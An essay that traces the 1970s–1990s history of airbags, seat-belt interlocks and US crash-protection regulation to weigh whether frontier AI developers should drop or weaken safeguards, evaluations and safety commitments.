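# What the early history of the airbag suggests about dropping safety features from frontier AI

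## The airbag's path to general use, and the argument drawn from it

An airbag is a cushion that inflates in a car crash to keep the people in the front seats from hitting the steering wheel, dashboard or windscreen. General Motors sold airbags as an option on some large cars from 1974 to 1976. About 10,000 buyers chose them before the company stopped offering them. It joined other carmakers in opposing a federal rule that would have required airbags or an equivalent, and most new American cars did not have them until the 1990s. They are now compulsory. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US agency that writes car safety standards, credits frontal airbags with saving more than 50,000 lives.

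Companies that build AI models add protections to them and test them for dangers before release. These measures cost money, delay products and sometimes annoy customers, so a company with strong competitors has reasons to cut them. The airbag's history suggests that such a company should be slow to do so, because the airbag's poor sales in the 1970s turned out to be a bad guide to its value.

### How an airbag works, and why regulators wanted one

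Safety researchers of the 1950s and 1960s distinguished two collisions in every crash. The car hits something, and a moment later the occupants, still travelling at the car's old speed, hit the inside of the car. An airbag has to inflate between the two. A sensor detects the sudden deceleration and, if the crash is severe enough, triggers an inflator that fills the bag with gas. The threshold is a change in the car's speed of about 10 mph, according to Science Serving Society, a traffic-safety site. The bag bursts out of the steering column or dashboard, spreads the force of the stop over a large area of the body, and then deflates.

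The main difficulty with an airbag is inflating it in time. *Safety Sells* (Albaum, 2005) recounts that Ford was working on the idea by 1957 but got little further than identifying the main problems, which were finding a trigger and a gas that could fill the bag in the 40 milliseconds between the crash and the occupant's collision with the interior. In 1968 engineers from Ford and the parts supplier Eaton, Yale and Towne wrote that the sensor would have to signal within 20 milliseconds, which left about another 20 for the bag to fill.

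A seat belt is cheaper and simpler than an airbag, but somebody has to fasten it, and few Americans did. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers, observed more than 4,000 drivers of recent models around 1971 and found that 16 percent used lap belts in large metropolitan areas and 9 percent in small cities. In 1972 IIHS showed prime-time belt messages to half of a cable television network's 13,000 subscribers, as often as a major advertiser would. Belt use did not differ significantly between the two halves. Among drivers whose cars had a dashboard buzzer and warning light, 18 percent wore belts, compared with 16 percent of drivers without them, a difference that chance could explain.

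Regulators therefore became interested in passive restraints, devices that protect a car's occupants without their having to do anything. William Haddon, the first head of the agency that became NHTSA and later the president of IIHS, compared them to the pasteurisation of milk and the chlorination of water, which protect people who never think about either. The two kinds that emerged were the airbag and the automatic belt, which moves into place when the door closes or the car starts.

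Other ways to raise belt use included ignition interlocks and laws requiring people to buckle up. An interlock, which stops a car from starting until the front belts are fastened, appeared on most 1974 models, but drivers disliked it so much that Congress banned the requirement within about a year. After the Australian state of Victoria passed a belt law, observed belt use in its metropolitan areas rose to 75 percent. American carmakers favoured such laws over airbags, but no US state enacted one until New York did in 1984.

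### From patent to requirement

The long dispute over airbags was about Standard 208, the federal rule on protecting car occupants in crashes. Its first version, in 1967, required seat belts. Congress had told regulators to specify how well a car must perform and leave the design to the manufacturer, so later versions called for passive restraints and let each company choose between airbags and automatic belts. No federal rule specifically required airbags until 1991, although people at the time often spoke of "the airbag rule."

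The dates below come mainly from Albaum and from the Supreme Court opinion on FindLaw, a legal reference site. The last date comes from Kratzke (1995), *Regulatory History of Automatic Crash Protection in FMVSS 208* (FMVSS stands for Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard).

- 1952: John Hetrick applies for a US patent on an inflatable cushion for cars.
- 1969: The Department of Transportation proposes to require passive restraints by January 1972.
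- 1973: General Motors builds a test fleet of 1,000 Chevrolets with airbags.
- 1974–76: General Motors offers airbags to the public as the Air Cushion Restraint System (ACRS).
- 1976: Transportation Secretary William Coleman finds that airbags work, expects the public to reject them, and proposes a large trial instead of a requirement.
- 1977: His successor, Brock Adams, orders passive restraints in all new cars by the 1984 model year.
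- 1981: NHTSA rescinds the Adams rule before it takes effect.
- 1983: The U.S. Supreme Court's *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Assn. v. State Farm Mut* (1983), dated 24 June, holds that the agency had not justified the rescission.
- 1984: Secretary Elizabeth Dole issues a new rule, with a phase-in that the Justice Department dates from 1 September 1986.
- 1990 model year: The phase-in ends, and every new car must have a passive restraint of some kind.
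- 1991: Congress passes a statute that requires airbags in particular, for the driver and the front passenger.
- 1998: The airbag requirement covers all new cars and light trucks.

Ten model years passed between General Motors' last airbag option and the next one from an American manufacturer, which Ford offered on two of its 1986 models. NHTSA's summary says that frontal airbags were widely adopted by 1987. That is too early for the American market, because Ford had sold fewer than 800 of its airbag-equipped cars as of February 1987, according to Albaum's count.

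Regulation made carmakers install some kind of automatic restraint, but buyers had considerable influence over which kind. The Dole rule allowed automatic belts, and most manufacturers at first planned to use them. In Albaum's account, airbags displaced the belts because customers believed airbags were safer. This last stage does not fit a story in which the market failed and the government corrected it.

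### How far to trust the main source

Martin Albaum's book is the fullest account of these events among the sources here, but he was on one side of them. He sat for eighteen years, until 1991, on the board of IIHS, a leading campaigner for airbags, and was an officer of a car insurance company that actively supported airbag requirements. IIHS supported the study and shares its copyright. Albaum discloses most of this in his foreword, disclaims "any pretensions to neutrality or objectivity", and says that IIHS never tried to guide his positions. He also took a small part in the events, as a member of the IIHS board when it voted in 1986 to back a Ford petition that made it easier to meet the rule with an airbag on the driver's side only.

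In the mid-1970s, insurers faced rising costs for injury claims and repairs while regulators held down premiums. Haddon and the insurer Allstate persuaded the insurance industry that compulsory passive restraints would help to control costs. A book from the insurance side is likely to be hard on the carmakers, and this one sometimes is.

The book also includes a fair amount of evidence that does not suit its sponsor. Albaum reports that the IIHS comparison of airbags with lap and shoulder belts in real crashes was not statistically significant, and that in 1988 an IIHS affiliate found no real difference in insurance injury costs between cars with and without airbags. He interviewed the campaigners, but also Ford executives and the official who rescinded the rule. His footnotes cite hearing transcripts, company letters and the *Federal Register*, which readers can check. The book is a good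 authority on who did what and when, but its account of people's motives, and of whether General Motors tried hard enough to sell the airbag, needs support from other sources.

### What counts as a safety feature in AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A safeguard is a measure built into or around such a model to prevent harm, such as a filter that detects a request for help with a biological weapon and blocks the answer. A pre-deployment evaluation tests a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before its release. In one common kind, testers record how far the model gets when asked to break into a simulated computer network.

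Developers also publish documents about safety. A safety framework is a developer's policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do if a model reaches a set level of risk. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. A system card, which some developers call a model card, describes a model's safety tests and safeguards. OpenAI publishes system cards with its major GPT models.

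Of these, only the safeguard is much like an airbag. An evaluation is closer to a crash test, and a safety framework is closer to Standard 208, except that the company writes it for itself. The difference matters for an argument about sales. A Buick buyer in 1975 could decline the airbag and save the money, but could not decline the crash tests. Similarly, chatbot users may complain about a filter or move to a rival that lacks one, but few will notice whether an evaluation took two weeks or two days. If a developer cuts an evaluation short, the reason is more likely to be the cost of the test or a release date than weak demand.

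From here on, "dropping a safety feature" means removing, weakening or shortening a safeguard, test, commitment or disclosure, or not carrying it over to the next model. The last is closest to what General Motors did when it stopped offering airbags as an option on its 1977 models, since it didn't remove them from cars it had already sold. An AI developer that runs its model on its own servers has more freedom, because it can remove a filter for every user at once.

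The definition is deliberately wide and includes some changes that nobody should regret. Under this definition, a developer drops a safeguard when it replaces a crude filter with a better one or stops refusing harmless medical questions.

### The argument, premise by premise

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. General Motors withdrew a useful safety feature after it sold poorly.
2. The interests of the company and its dealers helped to produce the verdict that buyers did not want it.
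3. Later evidence favoured the feature.
4. Developers of frontier AI face similar incentives when they decide whether a safety feature is worth keeping.
5. So they should drop safety features slowly, and only for reasons that they can state and defend.

The second premise is disputed, unlike the withdrawal, but it has support from a source not backed by an insurer. *Passive Restraint Systems; The Bag and the Belt*, a chapter in a background paper from Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, notes that General Motors cited insufficient demand when it cancelled production, and that company officials later acknowledged that their failure to promote the airbag was part of the cause. However, a later study for NHTSA found no lack of commitment on the company's part.

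The obvious evidence for the third premise is NHTSA's figure of 50,000 lives saved, but most of those lives were saved by a later design. NHTSA also says that engineers had to redesign early airbags so that the bag itself would not injure or kill people, especially women and children. The people most at risk were out-of-position occupants, those too close to an airbag when it inflates. The later evidence favoured the airbag after two more decades of engineering. It may not have favoured the 1974 version, and the argument is weaker if it did not.

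The fourth premise extends the argument from cars to AI, and no fact about cars can establish it. But the car history does suggest a mechanism to look for. In its report on the bill that became the 1966 car safety act, a Senate committee wrote that the individual buyer "is incapable of evaluating the comparative safety of competing model cars". When buyers can't judge a product's safety, its sales reveal little about whether its safety features work, and a seller who relies on sales will sometimes drop a good one. Buyers of AI models may well have this problem, since models are harder to inspect than cars. Demand is also a poor guide for AI because some safety features protect people other than the customer. An airbag mainly protects the people in the car, whereas a filter against weapons advice protects strangers, which customers have little reason to pay for.

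The argument supports delaying the removal of a safety feature and giving reasons for it, but not prohibiting it. American law already treats public agencies in a similar way because of this dispute. In 1983 the carmakers' association told the Supreme Court that courts should review the revocation of a safety rule no more closely than a decision not to write one. The Court disagreed, holding that an agency that revokes a rule is reversing its own earlier judgment and has to give a satisfactory explanation. That duty comes from statutes and binds agencies, not companies. Still, the reasoning applies fairly well to a developer that once judged a safeguard necessary and now wants to remove it.

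### How much one case can prove

Albaum warns in his foreword that "a single case can never establish any generalization", and he was writing only about car regulation. The airbag's history can refute a sweeping claim, such as the claim that a safety feature that sells badly must be a bad one. When a company says its customers do not want some protection, the history can also suggest checking how hard the company tried to sell it and who gains if customers turn it down.

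The airbag's history cannot show how often companies are wrong to withdraw a safety feature. Estimating that would require a list of withdrawn features, including those nobody missed, and the airbag is famous because it came back. The ignition interlock disappeared in the same decade and did not return to American cars as a general requirement. Someone who reasoned from the interlock alone might conclude that the public is a good judge of which safety features it needs.

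A single case also cannot separate the effects of causes that acted together. General Motors launched its airbag option just as an oil embargo was ruining the market for the large cars that carried it, and while the government kept changing its mind about whether to make airbags compulsory.

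## The case for caution: withdrawal is easy and return is slow

Airbag campaigners in the 1970s complained most about delay. They believed that airbags already worked, so every year without them led to more deaths, and that each postponement encouraged carmakers to ask for another.

In early 1974, within months of the first airbag sales, Ralph Nader, the best-known American consumer advocate of the time, argued in *Deflating the Airbag* that the transportation secretary, Claude Brinegar, and the head of NHTSA, James Gregory, were helping the airbag's opponents inside General Motors simply by delaying the rule. He wrote that the company was "hardly promoting" the option. He was unfair to Gregory, who proposed that March to require passive restraints from the 1977 model year and in 1976, according to Albaum, urged Coleman to go ahead with a rule. Coleman called another hearing instead, and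 Nader wrote to him that more delay would "condemn hundreds of thousands more individuals to death and serious injury".

By 1980 Nader was warning about a chain of withdrawals. If General Motors dropped the airbag, he predicted in *The Air Bag Dust*, most of the world's carmakers would keep rejecting it and would meet Standard 208 with automatic belts. Motorists would disconnect the belts and complain to Congress, and the whole standard might be scrapped. Much of this came true within two years. In February 1981 Ford cancelled the airbag it had planned for its large Lincolns. In October NHTSA rescinded the rule because nearly every car was going to have belts that its owner could detach, though most motorists did not yet have such belts to disconnect. Nader was less reliable on the engineering. He wrote in the same column that General Motors had solved the "remaining minor technical problems",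 but airbags killed children in the 1990s.

Haddon told NHTSA's 1981 hearing that an airbag, once installed, is always in use, and that the agency had done nothing to make airbags available. Later measurements did not support his 1976 testimony that airbags alone were at least as effective as lap and shoulder belts when worn. If he had been right, delay would have been very harmful.

In 1981 Joan Claybrook, who had run NHTSA under President Carter before joining Nader's group Public Citizen, objected to the government's reason for considering dropping the requirement, which was that carmakers had chosen belts that people would not wear. She said this would "delegate to the auto companies the ability to decide the issue". A company could offer the worst version of a safety feature, wait for the public to dislike it, and then cite that dislike as grounds for dropping the requirement. An AI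 developer could do much the same without meaning to. If its filter is crude and refuses harmless medical questions, the resulting complaints are poor evidence of how useful a better filter would be.

The campaigners disagreed about how much delay was reasonable. Claybrook supported the 1977 rule, which gave the industry four years to prepare, and Nader called for her to resign over it. Writing long afterwards, Albaum concluded that "many lives were lost that could have been saved by airbags" and that the American carmakers' opposition clearly caused the delay. He counts the losses from the mid-1970s, when he thinks airbags first became feasible.

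### What a year of delay cost

A car built without an airbag usually never gets one. If the number of cars on the road is steady, building one model year without airbags leads to as many extra deaths over those cars' lifetimes as airbags would prevent in a single year if every car had them. Estimates per year and per model year can therefore be compared directly.

In August 1974, NHTSA published its first major cost-benefit study of the question, comparing two ways of equipping every passenger car in the country. Belts with an ignition interlock, at $100 a car, would prevent 340,000 injuries and 7,000 deaths a year. Airbags with lap belts, at $210 a car, would prevent 1,000,000 injuries and 15,600 deaths a year, 8,600 more deaths than the belts with an interlock.

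All the American manufacturers rejected the study, disputing its figures for the cost of airbags and for the effectiveness of both devices. Then in October Congress banned the interlock requirement, which removed one side of the comparison. NHTSA issued a revised study in December. It raised the cost of airbags somewhat and lowered their assumed effectiveness in side and rollover crashes, and it now estimated that airbags with lap belts would save 11,600 lives per model year. But an airbag's value depended heavily on how few people buckled up, and the agency expected belt use to sink to 20 percent without the interlock. It estimated that belts with a simple reminder would save only 2,700 lives. The difference was 8,900, slightly more than before, because the agency had cut its estimate for belts by 4,300 lives and its estimate for airbags by 4,000.

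Coleman's December 1976 figure of 12,000 lives a year is nearly the same estimate as NHTSA's 8,900, but it includes lives that belts were already saving. In his table, airbags and lap belts would prevent 12,100 deaths a year and belt use at the time prevented 3,000, so switching would save about 9,100 more. Coleman accepted these numbers and still declined to require airbags.

The next estimate was much smaller. In February 1981 the Transportation Department proposed to postpone the rule by a year for large cars, which were due to comply first, and conceded that this would mean 600 more deaths and 4,300 more serious injuries. By April it had lowered its estimate of deaths to between 75 and 490. These figures cover one model year of one shrinking class of car. They also date from a time when carmakers had mostly given up on airbags and planned to install automatic belts, which NHTSA thought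 anywhere from 15 to 60 percent of people would wear.

The wide range of estimates for belt use mattered a great deal. William Nordhaus, a Yale economist hired by car insurers, assumed 60 percent use and found that the costs of the one-year delay were about five times its benefits. NHTSA disagreed with him mainly about belt use. It also considered the effect on the industry, estimating that it would lose $292 million in profits and 13,200 jobs if the rule took effect on time. NHTSA went ahead with the delay.

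All of these estimates depend on assumptions about how well the devices work, and the assumptions for airbags were too optimistic. NHTSA had been assuming that an airbag alone would prevent 40 percent of deaths, and in its analysis for the 1984 Dole rule it widened this to between 20 and 40 percent. In that range, with belt use unchanged at 12.5 percent, airbags would save between 4,570 and 9,110 lives a year. In 2001 NHTSA reported from real crashes that airbags alone reduced drivers' deaths by 14 percent. Scaling either end of the 1984 range down to 14 percent gives about 3,200 lives a year.

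| Estimate | What it counts | Lives |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA, August 1974 | Airbags and lap belts, less belts with an interlock | 8,600 a year |
| NHTSA, December 1974 | Airbags and lap belts, less belts with a reminder | 8,900 per model year |
| Coleman, December 1976 | Airbags and lap belts, with nothing subtracted | 12,100 a year |
| Coleman, December 1976 | The same, less existing belt use | 9,100 a year |
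| Transportation Department, February 1981 | One-year delay, large cars only | 600 |
| Transportation Department, April 1981 | The same delay, with belt use uncertain | 75–490 |
| Transportation Department, July 1984 | Airbags that prevent 20–40 percent of deaths, less existing belt use | 4,570–9,110 a year |
| The 1984 estimate, rescaled | Airbags that prevent 14 percent of deaths | about 3,200 a year |

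So a year's delay led to a little over a third as many deaths as officials believed in the 1970s. A panel of four General Motors engineers had come closer in 1973, when they estimated that airbags would have saved 18 percent of the people killed in a sample of fatal crashes. Allstate, the insurer that campaigned hardest for airbags, told the Senate that the sample was biased.

The number of lives lost over the whole dispute depends on when it should have ended. Gregory's 1974 proposal would have covered new cars from the 1977 model year, but the rule that finally took effect didn't cover all new cars until the 1990 model year, thirteen model years later. About 116,000 lives were lost to that delay if each model year accounts for 8,900, or about 42,000 if each accounts for 3,200. The Adams rule would have covered all new cars by the 1984 model year, which makes the delay six model years and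 the loss about 19,000 lives at the lower rate.

Even the lower totals are probably too high. They are based on the assumptions that carmakers would have complied by installing airbags rather than cheaper belts, and that airbags designed in 1976 would have worked as well as those NHTSA measured in 2001. They are also based on constant belt use of 12.5 percent, although belt use had reached 42 percent in NHTSA's 19-city survey by 1987, and airbags add less protection for people already wearing belts. Halving the totals would still leave thousands of lives lost.

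### How the suppliers left

Carmakers bought most of the parts of an airbag from other companies, and those companies needed orders. By May 1975, while General Motors was still selling airbags as an option, Albaum found that none of the likely suppliers was still preparing to make them. Rocket Research, Thiokol, Olin, Eaton and Allied Chemical had all given up, and most had also stopped funding research. Allied said it had found a way to fold the bag that removed the danger to children sitting too close, but it did not expect to make airbags in any quantity unless the government required them.

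Starting again would have been slow. General Motors told NHTSA in 1975 that it would need 48 months to equip all its cars, and Ford said 52. Both companies opposed the rule and had reason to give long estimates. But even Thiokol, which wanted the business, said in 1977 that mass production was 36 months away.

The Adams rule of 1977 revived some of the work, but Eaton left the business in 1978, and Allied followed that December after concluding that the great majority of cars would have automatic belts. Other firms still held letters of intent from the carmakers, and NHTSA thought in 1979 that supplies would be adequate. Then in June 1980 General Motors cancelled the airbags planned for its 1982 models to save about $20 million in capital investment. Nader reported in *Is GM Full of Hot Air?* that the company would have to pay damages to about 100 suppliers to get out of its commitments on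 airbags and bench seats, and that some observers therefore thought it was bluffing.

In the same column, Nader cited Mercedes-Benz as proof that a carmaker could put airbags in every car it sold in the United States. Mercedes planned to do so from the 1982 model year. The government's delay came while the company was still preparing, and it put off its decision. It did not announce airbags for American buyers until January 1983.

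The quickest withdrawal followed the rescission of October 1981. Carmakers began to dismantle their passive restraint programmes within hours, according to the federal appeals court that heard the insurers' challenge. When the court ruled against the rescission seven months later, the companies said they would need at least 12 months from the start of the next model year to catch up. They and NHTSA later said that not all new cars could comply until the 1986 model year. The insurers ridiculed this estimate, and the programmes were mainly for belts. Still, the example shows that a few months without a rule can delay compliance by years, or at least give companies a plausible reason to claim that it has.

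Some airbag work survived because of Raymond Peck, the head of NHTSA, who had rescinded the rule. Peck said he believed airbags saved lives but that requiring them was not cost-effective, and he looked for other ways to get them into cars. He and Ford worked out a plan for the government to order 5,000 compact cars with driver's airbags, which Ford could build using a mothballed pilot plant. NHTSA also gave one small company $458,000 to fit airbags to as many as 500 police cars, and another $588,000 to develop a mechanical version. Albaum thinks airbags would probably have disappeared in the early 1980s without this kind of help. That may be too strong, since Mercedes had already delivered more than 1,100 cars with airbags in Europe, where no government required them.

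Withdrawal also stopped the supply of evidence. In 1975 General Motors argued that 44 airbag inflations in 11,000 car-years were too few to justify a requirement. It was right about the statistics, but it was about to stop selling the cars that would have supplied more data. A year later Gregory counted 89 inflations and called the shortage of crash data the "Achilles heel" of the case for a rule. No new cars with airbags went on the road in the United States during the Carter years. In 1984 the Transportation Department still had to base its estimates of effectiveness on its engineers' judgement.

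Airbags eventually recovered quickly, which counts against part of this argument. Ford could make only 12,000 cars a year with driver's airbags in 1986, and a shortage of manufacturing capacity held back General Motors and the Japanese companies when demand rose sharply. But American buyers bought more than 500,000 cars with driver's airbags in the 1989 model year and more than 2.3 million in 1990. Most of the delay came from deciding whether to install airbags, since manufacturing capacity grew within a few years once carmakers wanted them.

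### When dropping a feature is the worse mistake

The campaigners' argument can be put as a comparison of two mistakes, dropping a feature that was worth having and keeping one that was not. Let *p* be the chance that the feature is worth having. If it is, let *b* be its net value each year, and let *t* be the number of years before a company that dropped it has it back, including the time it takes to notice the mistake. If it is not, let *c* be the net cost of keeping it each year, and *s* the number of years before somebody notices and removes it. Keeping the feature is the better bet when

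*p* × *b* × *t* > (1 − *p*) × *c* × *s*

If withdrawal is easy and return is slow, *t* is larger than *s*. For airbags from American manufacturers, *t* was ten model years. A carmaker can drop an unsuccessful option much faster, so suppose that *s* is two years. If *b* and *c* are equal, the company should keep the feature unless the chance that it is worth having is below one in six. But if *c* is five times *b*, that offsets the slow return, and the company should keep the feature only if it is more likely than not to be worth having.

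The claim fails when keeping a bad feature is expensive enough, or when removing it takes as long as bringing a good one back. The expense depends on scale. General Motors said in 1975 that it had lost $250 on each airbag system it sold. Over about 10,000 cars, that is $2.5 million, compared with the $60 million it had already spent on the project. A programme of that size saves few lives, but it keeps suppliers in business and produces crash data, which both shorten *t*.

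The case for caution is much stronger as a reason to keep a small programme going than as a reason to put a doubtful device in every car. In 1983 the Transportation Department estimated that front-seat airbags would add $320 to the price of a car if carmakers made them in large numbers. Americans bought about 10 million new cars a year, so fitting airbags to all of them would have cost $3.2 billion a year. If airbags saved 3,200 lives a year, that would be $1 million for each life saved, before counting any injuries avoided. The figure would fall to about $350,000 at the department's highest estimate of lives saved. It would rise to about $3.4 million if airbags saved 3,200 lives a year but cost $1,100 a car, the price General Motors quoted in 1981.

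Sometimes *s* is long too. Coleman feared that Congress would strike down an unpopular airbag rule after the industry had spent $600 million, and that this would seriously damage public trust in safety regulation. He had in mind the interlock requirement, which did not last long. In Albaum's account, the reaction to it still weighed on airbag regulation for the next ten years. A safety feature that people hate can do damage long after it is removed. A feature can also injure people, as the early passenger airbags did, and then *c* includes lives as well as money.

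For AI, *t* depends on what the developer drops. If a company runs a model on its own servers, it can switch a filter back on within hours, so nearly all of *t* is the time it takes to notice the harm. That time will be short unless the company has also stopped monitoring for misuse. If a company publishes a model for anyone to download, it cannot add a missing safeguard to the copies people already have, so *t* has no clear end. Testing teams are the closest match to the airbag suppliers. Specialists who leave take their experience with them, and an outside testing firm that depends on contracts from a few developers is in much the same position as Thiokol in 1975.

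The argument about slow return therefore applies poorly to a filter on a hosted model, because *t* and *s* may both be a matter of days. The case for keeping the filter has to rest on *b*, the harm it prevents while running. Switching off a filter against weapons advice for a few days could allow harm that switching it back on would not undo.

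## The case against that lesson: some features deserve to go

In May 1975 NHTSA held a five-day public meeting on passive restraints, and General Motors presented the most detailed case against requiring them. The company had already spent $60 million and was losing $250 on each system, and fitting airbags to all its cars would take another $400 million. It estimated that they would add $218 to the cost of a car, which would cut new car sales by 5 percent and eliminate more than 100,000 jobs.

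General Motors told the meeting, as Albaum records, that its airbags were performing reliably and had injured nobody, but objected that they added too little to the belts already in the car. The company's panel of engineers had estimated in 1973 that lap and shoulder belts, if worn, would have saved 31 percent of the people killed in 706 fatal crashes, and that airbags with lap belts would have saved 29 percent. On those figures, a driver willing to buckle up would pay $218 for no added protection. General Motors proposed laws requiring people to wear belts, and five more years of data from the road. Otherwise it wanted to leave the airbag to normal business competition.

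The oil embargo made the economics worse. General Motors was turning to smaller, more economical cars, and its engineers did not yet have an airbag for subcompacts.

The $400 million matters more than the $60 million because the company could still choose not to spend it. The $60 million was already gone, and a loss on 10,000 units is a poor guide to the cost of making a million. But the comparison with belts holds only for people who wore them, and few Americans did. It was also odd for a company that was about to stop selling airbags to propose leaving them to competition.

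### Did the market get it right?

In *Automobile Air Bags in the 1990s*, the economists Mannering and Winston (1995) concluded that the market for airbags had generally worked efficiently. They found that carmakers offered airbags because buyers were willing to pay for them, and that buyers became more willing as they heard about real crashes from the media and their friends. They argued that this cast doubt on the value of car safety regulation and official information campaigns. On this reading, General Motors made no mistake when it withdrew airbags in 1976, because few people wanted them yet and the industry brought them back once people did.

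The airbag's rapid spread supports them. By the 1994 model year, 91 percent of American car models had airbags, well before the law required them. Airbags also became common in northern Europe in the early 1990s, although no European government required them. Side airbags, which Volvo introduced on a 1995 model, were in about a third of new American vehicles by the end of 2002, also without a mandate. IIHS found that side airbags protecting both head and torso reduced driver deaths in driver-side collisions by 45 percent.

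Albaum replies that Mannering and Winston ignore the role of regulation in the 1980s, when it kept airbags from being abandoned despite little demand from buyers and then encouraged carmakers to offer them on the driver's side. Their own finding supports this reply, because if demand grew out of news about real crashes, cars with airbags had to be on the road first. The most famous of those crashes came in March 1990, when two Chrysler LeBarons with airbags hit each other head-on in Culpeper, Virginia, and both drivers walked away. That was during the first model year in which every new car needed a passive restraint. European demand rose only after magazines there had reported the American experience, and side airbags came from companies that already knew frontal ones would sell. Mannering and Winston explain well why airbags spread so fast once people had seen them work, but they explain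 less well where the first few hundred thousand would have come from without regulation.

Not everyone wanted an airbag even then. Rohlfs, Sullivan and Kniesner (2015), in *New Estimates of the Value of a Statistical Life*, used the model years in which airbags became available on particular used cars to estimate how much buyers valued them. The median buyer's valuation implied $9 million to $11 million per life saved, or roughly $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death. The estimates are imprecise, but a sizeable share of buyers would have paid to be without an airbag, probably because they distrusted the technology.

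The philosopher Loren Lomasky wrote, when airbag deaths were near their peak, that airbags saved about two dozen lives for each one they took. But the deaths fell mainly on the young, the old, the frail and short drivers. In *Sudden Impact*, Lomasky (1997) objected that the law therefore knowingly made one identifiable group safer at the expense of another. That objection still holds when airbags save more lives than they take, but a design that is safer for the people at risk can answer it.

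In *An exploration of the offset hypothesis using disaggregate data*, Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) found that safety-conscious drivers were more likely to acquire airbags and antilock brakes, but that these devices had no significant effect on collisions or injuries. They inferred that drivers had used the extra protection to travel faster.

This finding conflicts less with the official estimates than it appears to. IIHS, for example, compared driver deaths in frontal crashes with driver deaths in other crashes. That method measures an airbag's effect once a crash happens, and would miss any additional crashes caused by faster driving. Early airbags also caused minor injuries in about half of inflations while preventing many serious ones, so a count that combined minor and serious injuries could show no benefit. IIHS did observe in 1990 that drivers with airbags were just as likely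 to wear their belts as drivers without them, which is evidence against the theory of riskier driving.

### The ignition interlock

The interlock is the critics' best example of a safety feature that did harm by being unpopular. Carmakers wanted more time before they had to install passive restraints, and in 1971 NHTSA gave them until August 1975 if they fitted interlocks in the meantime. The agency cited no evidence that interlocks worked, because none existed.

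The only federal trial before the interlock went on sale used rental cars, according to the Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004), a review of belt technology. Drivers wore belts on 23 percent of trips in cars with no reminder, about 50 percent with a buzzer and light, and 56 percent with an interlock. The difference between the buzzer and the interlock was not significant. A third of the drivers in each group said they would disconnect the system in their own cars. General Motors, Chrysler, American Motors and Fiat asked NHTSA to drop the interlock, fearing that it would break down and annoy customers. NHTSA answered that the manufacturers were responsible for their own quality control.

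Drivers had defeated the 1972 buzzers by knotting the belt or leaving it fastened behind them. The interlock was designed to stop this. Sensors detected whether someone was sitting in the driver's or right front seat, and whether the belt there was latched or pulled out more than four inches. The engine would start only if the person sat down first and then latched the belt or pulled it out. A buzzer sounded if anyone unfastened a belt during the trip.

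The ignition interlock raised belt use a great deal. Observers at 138 sites in and around six cities found that 59 percent of drivers of 1974 models wore some kind of belt, compared with 28 percent of drivers of 1973 models, which had only the buzzer and light. The difference was larger for shoulder belts, worn by 48 percent of drivers of 1974 models and 7 percent of drivers of 1973 models. NHTSA's own survey of 19 cities put total belt use in the 1974 cars at 67 percent. These gains shrank as owners disconnected the interlock, often with a mechanic's help.

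The interlock made many people furious. By 19 October 1973, within weeks of the first sales, NHTSA had received more than 400 letters about it and estimated that over 98 percent of them were opposed. Newspapers ran stories of drivers stranded by a faulty sensor, and dealers said the interlock put off buyers. The conservative activist Phyllis Schlafly complained that it added $100 to the price of a car, and wrote that people who did not want safety devices "should be free to take their chances". Time (1974) predicted that future historians would be amazed at the anger a buzzing noise could arouse. This anger may have been less widespread than the letters suggested. When IIHS surveyed drivers of 1974 models, a large minority (at least 29 percent) named the interlock among the features they liked least.

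On 12 August 1974 the House of Representatives voted 339 to 49 for an amendment by Louis Wyman, a Republican from New Hampshire, to forbid the interlock and any belt warning other than a light. The amendment would also have let carmakers choose ordinary belts over passive restraints from the 1977 model year, which would have ended any prospect of compulsory airbags. Few members seemed to realise how much the amendment would change beyond the interlock, according to Time's *SAFETY*, a report on the vote. Even John Moss, the amendment's main opponent, made little effort to save the interlock and concentrated on protecting the passive restraint rule. In September the Senate voted 64 to 21 for a similar measure, then withdrew it because it was attached to the wrong bill.

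The final law banned the interlock and limited the buzzer to the eight seconds after a driver turned the key. NHTSA could still require airbags, but only after a public hearing, and Congress could cancel the rule within 60 days by a vote of both houses. The White House's file of advice to President Ford, *Enrolled Bill S. 355 Motor Vehicle and Schoolbus Safety Amendments of 1974* (1974), includes a Justice Department memorandum calling this congressional veto unconstitutional. The Transportation Department still recommended signing, describing the section on crash protection as "the most favorable compromise that was attainable". It also suggested that Ford publicly urge people to keep wearing seat belts, so that nobody would take the repeal as a judgment on seat belts. Ford signed the bill in late October.

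The eight-second reminder that replaced the interlock was close to useless. In a test with rental cars at Phoenix airport, 13.1 percent of drivers with the reminder wore lap and shoulder belts, compared with 12.8 percent of drivers with no reminder. Regulations still required the reminder three decades later.

The backlash also damaged other safety measures. NHTSA cited the interlock debate as a reason for delaying a final decision on the passive restraint rule it had proposed in March 1974. The trade magazine Automotive Fleet noted in *Air Bag Or Bag Of Wind?* (1974) that the committee drafting the ban on interlocks also had to decide whether the government could require airbags. Later that year Congress abolished the grants that rewarded states for passing belt laws, which carmakers said they preferred to airbags.

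The most damaging consequence of the interlock ban was the detachable automatic belt. In April 1974 NHTSA had decided that automatic belts must have a push-button release, so that people could get out after a crash, and had relied on an interlock and a buzzer to make them fasten the belt again. Congress banned the interlock, but the release stayed, so an owner could unlatch the belt once and never use it again. This led NHTSA to rescind the whole passive restraint rule in 1981.

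The interlock is therefore much better evidence that forcing an unwanted feature on people can set safety back than that unwanted features are bad. By NHTSA's 1974 estimates, replacing the interlock with a simple reminder led to about 4,300 more deaths per model year, nearly half as many as the agency attributed to the lack of airbags. The true figure was probably lower, because owners kept disconnecting the interlock. A columnist at The Detroit Bureau, a car industry news site, called the interlock a good idea that came too early and blamed its loss for some 175,000 deaths over 35 years. That is 5,000 a year, which is too many for the later years, when most Americans wore seat belts anyway.

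### A fairer sample of withdrawn features

To find out whether companies and regulators are usually wrong to drop safety features, researchers would have to choose cases without knowing how they turned out. They could, for instance, list every protective device that appeared on American cars or in Standard 208 between 1966 and 2000 and was later dropped or weakened. For each one, they would record the reason given and the evidence available at the time, and what later crashes showed.

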